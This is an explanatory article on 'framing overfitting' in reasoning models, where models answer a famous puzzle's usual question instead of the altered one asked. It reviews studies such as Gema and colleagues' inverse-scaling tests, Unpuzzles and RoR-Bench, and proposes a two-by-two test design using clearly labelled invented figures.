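# Overfitting to prompt framing in reasoning models

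## What the error is and how it differs from similar errors

Framing overfitting is an error in which a language model answers the question that a prompt's form usually implies, even though the prompt's content calls for a different answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested models on a question designed to provoke this error. The question describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and ends with "Calculate how many rooms there are." The intended answer is 1, since the text mentions a single room.

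Nearly all of that wording comes from the birthday paradox, a staple of probability courses. The usual version gives a probability and wants the number of people. If all 365 birthdays are equally likely, the chance of at least one shared birthday among n people is

P(n) = 1 − (365 × 364 × … × (365 − n + 1)) / 365ⁿ

which comes to 47.6% for 22 people and 50.7% for 23. Most people guess that it takes a far larger group, hence the word "paradox".

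A model that gets the altered question wrong starts by recognising the puzzle. Gema and colleagues found that responses typically opened with a line such as "This problem resembles the Birthday Paradox". They describe the next step in general terms, as an attempt to apply the complex solution to the famous problem. For this question, that would mean using the formula above to find the n that gives 50.7%, and answering 23. The arithmetic would be correct, and 23 is the right number of people, but the question asked for the number of rooms.

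The answer key is debatable. "In a room of n people" might be a general statement about any such room, in which case the text doesn't specify the number of rooms, and a careful reader could reply that there is no way to tell. But 23 is wrong on either reading. Gema and colleagues note that Google DeepMind put a question of this sort on a recruitment page in February 2025 to screen out the use of language models.

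### Traces, budgets and framing

A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the *reasoning trace*, before it answers. Some developers show the full trace, while others hide it or show a summary. This matters because the trace is the most direct evidence of where an answer went wrong. Gema and colleagues had full traces from Anthropic's Claude models but could not analyse those of OpenAI's o-series, so their diagnosis of the o-series model o3 relies on its scores.

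The *reasoning budget* is the amount of reasoning that a user asks of a model or allows it. For Claude and for open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), Gema and colleagues specified a number of tokens in the prompt, from 0 to 16,384. For the o-series, they used the built-in settings "low", "medium" and "high". Models wrote more when given larger budgets, but the correlation was modest, so the budget is only a rough measure of how much a model actually reasoned.

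Longer reasoning generally improves a model's answers, but on some tasks accuracy falls as the model reasons for longer. This is called *inverse scaling in test-time compute*, where test-time compute is the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model. Framing overfitting may show up as inverse scaling, but it need not.

*Framing* here means the recognisable form of a prompt, which includes its wording, its layout and the type of puzzle or question it looks like. *Content* means what the prompt states and asks. In the birthday question, the stock phrases about n people and shared birthdays are framing, while the single room and the request to count rooms are content. Relying on framing usually gives the right answer, because almost every text that looks like the birthday paradox is the birthday paradox. Gema and colleagues suspect that training has rewarded recognising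 known problems over analysing the question at hand. This is plausible, but their experiments tested finished models, not the training itself. The term "overfitting" is therefore used loosely here. In statistics, it describes a model that fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases.

To separate form from content, researchers write *matched pairs*, which are two prompts that differ only by a small change that alters the correct answer. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built thirty pairs from popular riddles. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. There is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday, and a model that still brings up the horse has answered the original riddle.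 Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, and all nine did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. The error therefore doesn't require a long reasoning trace, although most research on it concerns reasoning models.

### Four errors that look similar

A *distractor* is material in a prompt that is irrelevant to the answer, and *distraction* is an error that comes from using it. Gema and colleagues give an example from Claude Opus 4. In the prompt, you have a board game and a video game, and the question is how many games you have. The prompt also includes a 13% probability that the games are imported, a 61% probability about who gave them to you, and a friend's remarks that you are unlikely to have more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2. With no reasoning budget, the model answered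 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached 2 more than once in its trace but returned each time to the unexplained percentages, and it finally answered 13 × 2 = 26.

The model was still trying to count games throughout, but used the wrong numbers, whereas a model that answers 23 to the birthday question is answering a different question. The two errors can overlap, however. The 50.7% is irrelevant to the number of rooms, so it is a distractor as well as part of the framing. In the games example, Claude's final answer cited the word "calculate" as a reason to use the given figures instead of simply counting, which is an inference from the form of the prompt.

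Two changes to the prompt help distinguish framing overfitting from distraction. The first is to replace the birthday statistic with an equally irrelevant one that belongs to no famous puzzle, such as a 50.7% chance that at least two people in the room own a bicycle. The model should then recover if the familiar framing caused the error, but not if it tries to use every number in the prompt. The second is to add more irrelevant material, which should worsen distraction but can reduce framing overfitting by making the puzzle harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues saw this pattern most clearly in o3.

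*Sensitivity to trivial rewording* occurs when a model gives different answers to prompts that are worded differently but logically equivalent. For example, it might get "What is 15% of 80?" right and "Find 15% of 80" wrong. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) calls this kind of failure "framing effects". A model that overfits to framing instead keeps the same answer even though the question's meaning has changed. To tell the two errors apart, researchers can reword a question several times, keeping both its meaning and its recognisable form, and sample each version repeatedly. Scattered answers indicate instability. Framing overfitting would predict the same wrong answer every time, but a model that simply lacks the knowledge may also fail in the same way on each attempt, so the wrong answer should also be the correct answer to the familiar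 question, as 23 is.

*Invented facts*, usually called hallucinations, are false statements that a model presents as true. For example, a model asked who first posed the birthday problem might make up a name and a date. Checking each statement against the prompt and a reliable source reveals this kind of error. The same check may not catch the error in the answer 23, because everything it states about birthdays is true. That error may appear only when someone compares the whole answer with the request.

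*Misreading a condition* is the hardest of the four to separate. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses it most clearly. One of its puzzles alters the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits breeds month after month and the population grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A model without extended reasoning got this right, but a reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

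The trace shows that the model registered the infertility condition and then overrode it, whereas a model that misread the condition would have taken "infertile" for "fertile" from the start. Jang and colleagues build this distinction into their scoring by first checking whether the early part of a trace reflects the stated conditions. The error can also involve hallucination, as in the rabbit problem, where the model invented "temporarily". Where the developer hides the trace, the evidence has to come from a control question that puts the same condition into a problem that doesn't resemble a famous one. If the model mishandles infertility there too, it has a reading problem. If it fails only with the Fibonacci rabbits, the familiar form is the more likely cause.

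### Overlapping names

Jang and colleagues call their version of the error *reasoning rigidity*, and they limit it to cases where the model understood the conditions and then overrode them in favour of a familiar solution. Framing overfitting is wider, since it also covers a model that recognises the birthday paradox and misses the final sentence. The user gets 23 either way, but the distinction might matter to someone trying to fix the model. A model that overlooked a condition may only need to have it pointed out, while one that understood the condition and overrode it may override the reminder too.

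Other labels suggest a cause. *Recitation*, in its plain sense, suggests that the model is repeating a solution from memory. *Misguided attention* suggests that it has given weight to the wrong part of the prompt. Either or both could explain the error on the birthday question, and the wrong answer alone does not show which. *Mental set*, a term from psychology, means persisting with a strategy because it has worked before. It includes cases in which the old strategy is merely slow, so a person or a model can have a mental set and still be right. The "framing effect" in decision psychology is a separate phenomenon, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses.

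### The water jars

Psychologists have known about the human counterpart of this error since at least 1942, when Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a quantity of water using three jars of fixed size. In one example, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127, jar C holds 3, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave his subjects a series of practice problems that could all be solved by this method, B − A − 2C, followed by problems that did not need it.

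*Mind the Trap*, a later study of whether mindfulness practice reduces rigidity, lists problems adapted from Luchins's. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18, the recipe works (39 − 15 − 6), but so does 15 + 3. Most of Luchins's trained subjects kept using the recipe, while nearly everyone in a control group that had skipped the practice used the shorter method. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6, the recipe fails because it gives 9, but 14 − 8 works. People who have learned the recipe solve such problems more slowly or not at all, according to the summary of this research in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder. People asked to think aloud kept starting with the wrong element even while searching for an alternative.

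In the altered birthday question, as in the problem with the 14-unit jar, the habitual method gives a wrong result rather than just wasting effort. But the habit has a different source. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes a short-term mental set, which forms when someone repeats one solution over a brief period, from a long-term set, which rests on prior knowledge, especially expertise. Luchins's subjects had learned their method minutes earlier, while a model that has met the birthday paradox many times in training is closer to the expert.

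Researchers have applied the idea to language models since at least 2023. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect* to look for the Einstellung effect, named after the German word for "set" or "attitude". *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) followed Luchins's design much more closely, with equations in place of jars. Solving 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? requires adding up the left side and subtracting 3. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel, so the answer is just 5 + 9. If models form a short-term set, solving a series of equations of the first kind should make them worse at handling the second kind.

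The results do not show that working through the long equations first made the models worse at the shortcut equations. GPT-4o solved about two of six shortcut equations on their own and four of six after the long ones. When also told to reason step by step, it solved four of six either way. Accuracy fell in only one of six comparisons, when the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from one correct answer to none. Haq and colleagues nevertheless infer a mental set because the models took three steps under the step-by-step instruction where people need one. This interpretation seems strained, because the number of steps rose with an instruction to write out steps and did not depend on the order of the problems, which is what induces a set in Luchins's procedure.

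Six problems per condition were too few to show much, and none of the three models (the third was Llama-3.1-70B) was a reasoning model. The equations also have no counterpart to the 14-unit jar, because adding up the whole left side and subtracting gives the right answer to a shortcut equation too. A model that kept using the long method would do extra work without necessarily getting anything wrong.

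## Experiments that add distractors to a question

Researchers have measured distraction since at least 2023 by adding irrelevant sentences to math word problems. GSM-IC, which Shi and colleagues published that year, adds them to problems from GSM8K, a standard grade-school set. GSM-NoOp, from 2024, adds statements that seem to matter but don't affect the calculation, such as a remark that some of the fruit being counted is smaller than average.

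By mid-2025, GSM-IC was no longer difficult for leading reasoning models. Gema and colleagues reran it on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, keeping only the hardest distractors, which matched the topic and characters of the problem and contained numbers in the range of the answer. Accuracy stayed high and barely changed with longer reasoning. They note that GSM-IC's distractors are easy, and for their own tests they put difficult-looking material inside very simple questions.

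### The counting tasks

Each counting question names two objects, such as a cat and a dog, then adds one to five distractors and asks how many objects there are. The answer is always 2. Gema and colleagues introduce the task with an example in which you have an apple and an orange of unknown varieties, and a friend tells you, as a riddle, that there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. The prompt ends with "Calculate how many fruits you have."

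One version of the task, Misleading Math, uses numerical statements like this one as distractors. The other, Misleading Python, uses snippets of Python code that suggest another way of counting, such as a loop. Each version has 2,500 questions, 500 for each number of distractors.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the *controlled* setup, they prompted the model with a token budget and a keyword ("think", "think harder" or "ultrathink"), and told it, in capitals, to use the whole budget. For a budget of zero, they switched off Claude's reasoning mode and gave open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. OpenAI's o-series models have no such switch, so their results start at the "low" setting.

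In the *natural* setup, Gema and colleagues told each model to reason step by step but did not mention a budget. Each model answered each question five times. The researchers sorted the five responses to each question by length and compared accuracy at each rank, from shortest to longest.

| Change in accuracy as reasoning gets longer | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math, controlled | falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | no clear trend | stable |
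| Misleading Math, natural | similar fall | falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors | slight fall, still above 92% |
| Misleading Python, controlled | falls from nearly 100% to about 80% | no clear trend | rises, but stays below Opus 4 |
| Misleading Python, natural | smaller fall | no clear trend | rises with one distractor, mixed with more |

Every model was almost perfect on Misleading Math with little or no reasoning, so the models were able to answer the question. R1's 70% is the score for its shortest traces in the natural setup, not for answers given without a trace.

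Because the counting tasks include no version without distractors, long reasoning alone might have caused the drop in accuracy. According to *When More Is Less*, a study of reasoning length in real and theoretical models, accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and the best length is shorter for easier tasks and for more capable models. For a strong model counting two objects, the best length is presumably close to zero.

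Other results suggest that the distractors did contribute. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lost accuracy on Misleading Math only when the prompt contained more than one distractor. Gema and colleagues also added remarks about language models, cognitive biases or the philosophy of perception to the same kind of counting question. Accuracy stayed near perfect at every length, dropping by at most about 2 percentage points. One remark, that 90% of models agreed with a user's preference for 4, even included a wrong total.

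So a distractor's effect depends on its subject. Gema and colleagues suggest that models can ignore material from an unrelated field. But Python code has little to do with fruit either, and they call the code out-of-domain in one place and in-domain in another. A simpler possibility is that numbers and code do harm because they look like inputs to a calculation.

If so, the counting tasks are closer to framing overfitting than the word "distractor" suggests. The apple question includes a distractor labeled as a riddle, followed by the instruction "Calculate", and both words imply that there is something to work out. Claude Opus 4 gave the word "Calculate" as a reason for its answer of 26 games.

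The answer key is also open to some doubt. Having an apple and an orange doesn't rule out having a banana, and Opus 4 noted in its answer about the games that there were "at least 2". The friend in that prompt remarks that you are unlikely to have more than 38 games, which is an odd thing to say about someone who owns two. People usually assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something, so a reader might suspect a larger collection. Some hesitation over 2 is therefore reasonable, though nothing in the prompt supports 26.

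### Length or confusion

The results from the natural setup face a serious objection, which is that a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly. Long traces and errors would then occur together even if length did no harm. The researchers sorted five responses to the same question by length after the model had written them, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the pattern. But the model may still get stuck in some runs and not others, and those runs will tend to be longer and less accurate.

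R1's fall from 70% to 30% occurred in this setup, and R1 showed no similar drop in the controlled one. Confusion could therefore explain this result, the most dramatic in the counting experiments, more easily than any of the others.

The controlled results are more reliable because Gema and colleagues set the budget before the model wrote anything and averaged over every response with that budget, whatever its length. A response stayed in the same group even if the model got stuck and wrote more. Opus 4's fall to 85–90% therefore reflects the change in instructions, not just a tendency for bad runs to be long.

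However, those instructions changed more than the length of the reasoning. Telling a model to "ultrathink" and spend thousands of tokens on a question about two pieces of fruit gives it some reason to treat the question as harder than it seems, so the instruction may act as part of the framing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4 also lost accuracy in the natural setup and when the prompt allowed it to stop early.

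Extra reasoning may also do harm by confusing the model, in which case the objection and the original claim are compatible. Zhou, Ling and colleagues, in *When More Thinking Hurts*, link extended reasoning to abandoning correct answers, as Opus 4 did in the games example. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* examines prompts such as "Wait" that make a model continue reasoning. Accuracy rose at first and then declined, and the paper's explanation is that more thinking makes a model's output more variable.

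Anthropic reports a related pattern on its Alignment Science blog. Across several kinds of task, models' errors became less consistent from run to run as the models reasoned for longer. If the counting errors follow this pattern, the wrong answers should vary between runs, such as 26 games in one and a different number in the next, whereas framing errors should repeat. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two patterns because all wrong answers lower it equally.

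### The famous-paradox questions

The traces from the counting tasks led Gema and colleagues to suspect that models were misjudging a question's difficulty from its framing. To test this, they wrote 812 further questions that imitate well-known paradoxes but ask for something trivial. The birthday question with its single room is one of them. Others imitate the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss and ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. The set has 92 questions with no distractors and 180 each with one, three, five and seven.

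In the controlled setup, accuracy tended to rise as the number of distractor puzzles increased. This happened across all the models, and most clearly in o3. If distraction were the only problem, accuracy should have been highest on the 92 questions without distractors and fallen with each added puzzle. Each puzzle supplies more numbers to misuse and puts more text between the model and the final question.

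Gema and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to the added puzzles, which make the paradox harder to recognise. They graph the accuracies but do not state how large the rise was.

The effect of reasoning length also fits this account. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on the paradox questions as they reasoned longer. For R1 and QwQ-32B, another open-weight model, the decline was most noticeable with fewer distractors, when the paradox should be easiest to recognise.

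Another possible explanation for the rise is that a model treats a prompt full of irrelevant puzzles as a trick question and reads the last sentence more carefully, even though it still recognises the birthday paradox. One could check this by counting how often the paradox is mentioned by name in the traces. If Gema and colleagues are right, the count should fall as distractors are added, but if the model is only treating the prompt as a trick question, the count could stay the same. Their paper describes the typical opening of a response but doesn't report this count.

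The two groups of questions may also differ in ways unrelated to distractors. The 92 questions in one group can't be paired one-to-one with the 180 in the other, and if some paradoxes are easier to see through than others, a different mix of paradoxes would change the score. Adding distractors to the same 92 questions would avoid this problem.

The disputed answer key is less of a problem for this comparison than for the raw scores. A model that answers that the number of rooms is unknown gets no credit, which lowers accuracy. But this should lower accuracy in every group, because adding seven unrelated puzzles doesn't change how unclear the number of rooms is.

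### How far the models really differ

In their abstract, Gema and colleagues write that Claude models become distracted, while OpenAI's o-series models "resist distractors but overfit to problem framings". Their results don't divide as clearly by developer.

Claude Opus 4 also did worse on the paradox questions with longer reasoning, and Gema and colleagues treat this as the same failure. Their main evidence that o3 overfits to framing is that its accuracy rose with added distractors, but the other models' accuracy rose too. If the rise shows that o3 overfits to framing, it shows that Claude does too, at least to some extent.

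The other half of the claim, that o-series models resist distractors, holds for Misleading Math but not for Misleading Python. In the controlled setup, the o-series models scored lower on Misleading Python than Opus 4 did, even after long reasoning had reduced Opus 4's accuracy. They improved with longer reasoning, so they do not show inverse scaling, but a model can improve this way and still be more distracted than another. Even on Misleading Math, o4-mini lost some accuracy in the natural setup when there were several distractors.

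On Misleading Math, o3 wrote shorter traces than Opus 4 or R1, and Gema and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain its stability. A model that stops early has less opportunity to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Showing that o3 is better at ignoring distractors would require comparing the models at similar trace lengths.

The evidence about o3 is also less direct, because Gema and colleagues could not analyse its traces. They inferred that o3 recognised the paradoxes from its results, which were poor when the paradox stood alone and better when other puzzles surrounded it. This is a sensible inference, but they did not observe the recognition directly in o3, the model most closely associated with framing overfitting.

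It is also unclear whether reasoning for longer made o3's framing errors worse. In the natural setup, its accuracy on the paradox questions was fairly stable across reasoning lengths. According to the caption of one appendix graph, the o-series models improve with longer reasoning on these questions, though from lower scores. The caption also wrongly calls the distractors Python snippets, so part of it may be left over from the code task. Either way, o3's errors on the paradoxes look more like mistakes it makes from the start than ones that develop as it reasons.

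### A two-by-two test

The counting and paradox questions can't measure how prone a given model is to each error, because they differ in their objects, correct answers and number of distractors. The paradox questions come both with and without distractors, but every counting question has at least one, so the counting questions have no baseline.

A better test would vary the familiar framing and the distractors independently. It would pair a question in a familiar form, such as the one about rooms and birthdays, with a plain version in which the statistic is about bicycles. It would ask each version with and without the same distractors, and keep the correct answer the same throughout. The accuracies in this table are invented to show how the test would work.

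| Invented accuracy (%) | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, plain form | 99 | 97 |
| Model A, familiar form | 40 | 65 |
| Model B, plain form | 99 | 70 |
| Model B, familiar form | 90 | 62 |

The *framing effect* is the change in accuracy from the plain form to the familiar form when neither has distractors. It is 40 − 99 = −59 percentage points for Model A and 90 − 99 = −9 for Model B. The *distraction effect* is the change in accuracy from adding distractors to the plain form. It is 97 − 99 = −2 percentage points for Model A and 70 − 99 = −29 for Model B.

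The *interaction* measures whether distractors have a different effect when the form is familiar:

interaction = (familiar with − familiar without) − (plain with − plain without)

For Model A, this is (65 − 40) − (97 − 99) = 25 + 2 = 27 points. For Model B, it is (62 − 90) − (70 − 99) = −28 + 29 = 1 point.

Model A clearly overfits to framing. It still does well on plain questions when distractors are added, but it fails most questions in the familiar form unless distractors make that form harder to recognize. Model B is mainly distractible. Distractors lower its score by nearly the same number of points in either form, and the familiar form lowers it comparatively little.

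The interaction needs careful interpretation because the same percentage-point drop is a larger change in odds when it starts near 100%. When Model B falls from 99% to 70% on plain questions, its odds of being right fall from 99 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, a 42-fold drop. When it falls from 90% to 62% on familiar questions, its odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, only a 5.5-fold drop. Measured in odds, Model B therefore also has a substantial interaction, almost as large as Model A's.

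The direction of the change is a safer guide than the size of the interaction, because it is the same in points, in odds or on any other scale that ranks higher accuracy above lower. Distractors lower Model A's accuracy in the plain form and raise it in the familiar form, while Model B's accuracy falls in both. A researcher looking for framing overfitting should therefore check whether distractors raise accuracy on familiar questions but not on plain ones before measuring the interaction.

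The test wouldn't need to be very large. With 180 questions in each of the four cells, the same number as in each of Gema and colleagues' groups with distractors, the 95% margin of error on the interaction would be about 10 or 11 points. That would be enough to distinguish Model A's 27 points from zero, but not Model B's single point. The margin would be wider if the questions weren't independent, for example if many of them were slight variations on the birthday paradox.

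Gema and colleagues have results for the familiar row of this table, but not for a plain row built from the same questions. Their results show the rise that framing overfitting predicts, most clearly in o3. Without the plain row, we can't tell how much of a model's failure on the bare birthday question comes from the famous puzzle and how much from being asked to count rooms, which is an odd request in any form.

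### Later tests of distraction

No one appears to have published a rerun of the counting or paradox tasks on models released in 2026. The closest later work is NoisyBench, which covers a wider range of tasks but still tests models from 2025. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built it from eleven existing datasets covering document search, reasoning, social bias and software tool use. They ran seven models on each dataset in four conditions: no distractor, a random document, an unrelated chat history, and a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote for that particular question. Each condition had 2,766 examples, after the researchers removed cases in which the distractor might help.

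Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with unrelated chats and 48.0 with hard negatives. The size of the drop depended on the task. With hard negatives, the model's score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, where a question requires facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. This may be because a misleading document can look like evidence about a factual question, while stray text has no obvious bearing on an equation. Even so, an updated version of DeepSeek R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on the same competition problems.

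Lee and colleagues emphasise a drop of up to 80%, which comes from the lowest-scoring model they tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They measured it with a harmonic mean, a type of average in which one very low score has a large effect. With hard negatives, this model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests, which pulled its harmonic mean down to 6.3. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores still falls a lot, from about 48 to 27, or roughly 45%.

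They also found that accuracy declined as traces got longer in the presence of distractors, but the objection about confusion in the natural setup applies here too. Their evidence on *attention* is more direct. Attention is how a language model weights different parts of its input when it produces the next token. The models gave disproportionate weight to distractors, especially when they answered wrongly. High attention doesn't prove that a distractor caused the error, but it is what we would expect if the model were using irrelevant material.

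NoisyBench has no altered versions of famous puzzles, so it measures distraction and provides little evidence about framing. Its results also don't suggest that distractors generally help. The rise that Gema and colleagues found was specific to questions whose original form was misleading.

Repeating the experiment on newer models would be fairly easy because the questions and code are public, and a rerun could add the missing plain versions. The dataset contains an identifying string that developers can use to keep those exact questions out of training data. But a newer model may still have learned the trick from other discussions of the birthday question, so a fair rerun would also need some newly altered puzzles.

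## Altered puzzles given to models and to people

Matched pairs, such as the two cowboy riddles, test framing overfitting more directly than added distractors do. A model that works from the content should solve both the original and the altered version, while one that relies on the form should solve the original but then apply the same answer, or at least the same method, to the altered version.

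*Misguided Attention*, by the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), collects dozens of such alterations. One changes the trolley problem, which asks whether you should divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the altered version, the five people are already dead and the one on the other track is alive. Diverting the trolley would kill one person and save no one, but a model that matches the puzzle to the original may still answer as if five lives could be saved.

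Another prompt inverts the Monty Hall problem. In the standard game, a car is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Your first pick is wrong two times in three, so you should switch. The altered game has cars behind two doors and a donkey behind the third, and the host reveals a car. Your first pick is now right two times in three, so you should keep it. According to cpldcpu, most models gave a strategy for winning the donkey instead of a car.

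The notes beside the prompts describe what "most" models did but give no scores, so the collection is more useful for its examples than as a measurement. According to the notes, models have steadily improved, especially since OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering.

To measure the error, researchers need to test a model on many pairs and count how often it solves both versions, neither, only the original, or only the altered one. Pairs that show framing overfitting are among those in which the model solves only the original. The usual summary is the gap in accuracy between original and altered versions, which equals the share of pairs in which the model solved only the original minus the share in which it solved only the altered version.

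### How far accuracy falls

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, created a set of puzzle pairs called Unpuzzles. They took 97 puzzles that are common on the internet and edited each one as little as possible to make the answer obvious. In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on, which leaves 10 lockers open. In the trivial version, only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 open. Gemini answered 10 for both versions.

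*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language set of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, most at elementary-school level. Annotators had to alter each original problem so that it required a completely different method. They could not just change the numbers, because models handle new numbers well. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

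Several models took both tests:

| Accuracy (%) | Unpuzzles, original | Unpuzzles, trivial | RoR-Bench text, original | RoR-Bench text, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 86.1 | 29.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 86.5 | 22.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 77.3 | 48.5 | 77.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4o (slightly different versions) | 75.3 | 19.6 | 72.9 | 21.3 |

All ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on the full set did worse on the trivial puzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 79.4% to 17.5%, and o3 had the smallest, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Since o3 solved 85 of the 97 originals and 72 of the 97 trivial puzzles, it solved the original but missed the trivial version in at least 13 pairs and at most 25. On RoR-Bench's text problems, the average drop was 52 percentage points.

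These gaps don't measure how often a typical alteration would make a model answer wrongly. Malek and colleagues told the people writing the trivial puzzles to choose originals that models already knew, check that large models got the edited version wrong, and try another edit if the models got it right. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it raises scores on the originals and lowers scores on the trivial versions. It may also have lowered scores most for whichever models the writers used for checking. Yan and colleagues also chose originals that leading models could solve, but their instructions to annotators don't mention discarding alterations that models got right.

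### Familiar wording or lack of ability

A model may fail a trivial puzzle because the familiar wording misled it or because it cannot do the reasoning. Malek and colleagues used a third version of each puzzle to distinguish between these explanations.

One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the three counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3, and these remainders stay different from one another. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, which shifts all three remainders by the same amount modulo 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.

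The trivial version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow chameleons can then pair off, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

The third version, which Malek and colleagues call *context-shifted*, has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The logic and the answer are the same as in the trivial chameleon puzzle, so a model that can't do the reasoning should fail both. If it solves the football version but fails the chameleon one, the familiar description probably caused the failure.

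Malek and colleagues made context-shifted versions of 64 trivial puzzles with simple answers. These are some of the scores on that subset:

| Accuracy on 64 puzzles (%) | Original | Trivial | Context-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

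All nine models tested this way did better on the context-shifted puzzles than on the trivial ones. GPT-4o gained 19 points, or about 12 puzzles. o3 gained only about three puzzles and had already done slightly better on the trivial versions than on the originals, so this subset gives little sign that o3 was overfitting to framing.

The way the puzzles were chosen also affects this comparison. Malek and colleagues had o1 or a Gemini Flash model write each context-shifted version, and kept it only if the same model could then solve it. They had selected the trivial puzzles partly because models failed them, so the two selection rules would produce a gap even if the wording made no difference. Some of the gain is probably real, because it also appears in models that wrote none of the puzzles, but a rewrite that one model can solve may be easier for other models too. Keeping every rewrite that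 preserved the logic would have been better.

The control could also understate the problem. A model might recognise the chameleon puzzle in the story about football fans, because the structure is unchanged, and reuse the same proof. This is one possible reason o1 still missed 41% of the context-shifted puzzles, which are supposed to be trivial.

The models' written solutions are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on comparing two sets of puzzles. Human annotators checked each solution for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found such assumptions or steps in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the trivial puzzles. In 22 of these, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong. These 22 solutions made up more than half of o1's 39 errors.

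One of the 22 was the Linda problem, a classic from the psychology of judgement. People read a description of Linda, a politically active woman, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second option, although a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts. The trivial version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 correctly explained the usual fallacy but chose the bank teller.

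A correct answer can also hide the influence of the original puzzle. On the trivial chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it calculated remainders and showed only that they didn't rule out an all-maroon island. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could meet in pairs and all turn maroon.

Some of Yan and colleagues' image problems use famous optical illusions, altered so that the usual explanation no longer gives the right answer. Three OpenAI models scored highest on the original images and lowest on the altered ones. o1, for example, fell from 90.2% to 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 63.2% on the originals, but fell less, to 38.2%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to name the illusion, while the Claude models usually didn't. This fits the idea that recognising the illusion causes the error, though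 the models differ in many other ways.

### Problems altered to have no solution

In 32 of RoR-Bench's text pairs, the altered problem can't be solved. One asks how to find the odd ball out with an inaccurate balance, and another asks which way the smoke blows from an electric locomotive. Models did even worse on these than on the other altered problems, with o1 getting 13.8% right, o3-mini 6.3% and DeepSeek R1 3.1%.

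Scores on RoR-Bench are low even without the unsolvable problems. On the remaining 126 altered problems, o1's accuracy is about 34%, compared with 30% for the full set, and R1's is about 28%, compared with 23%.

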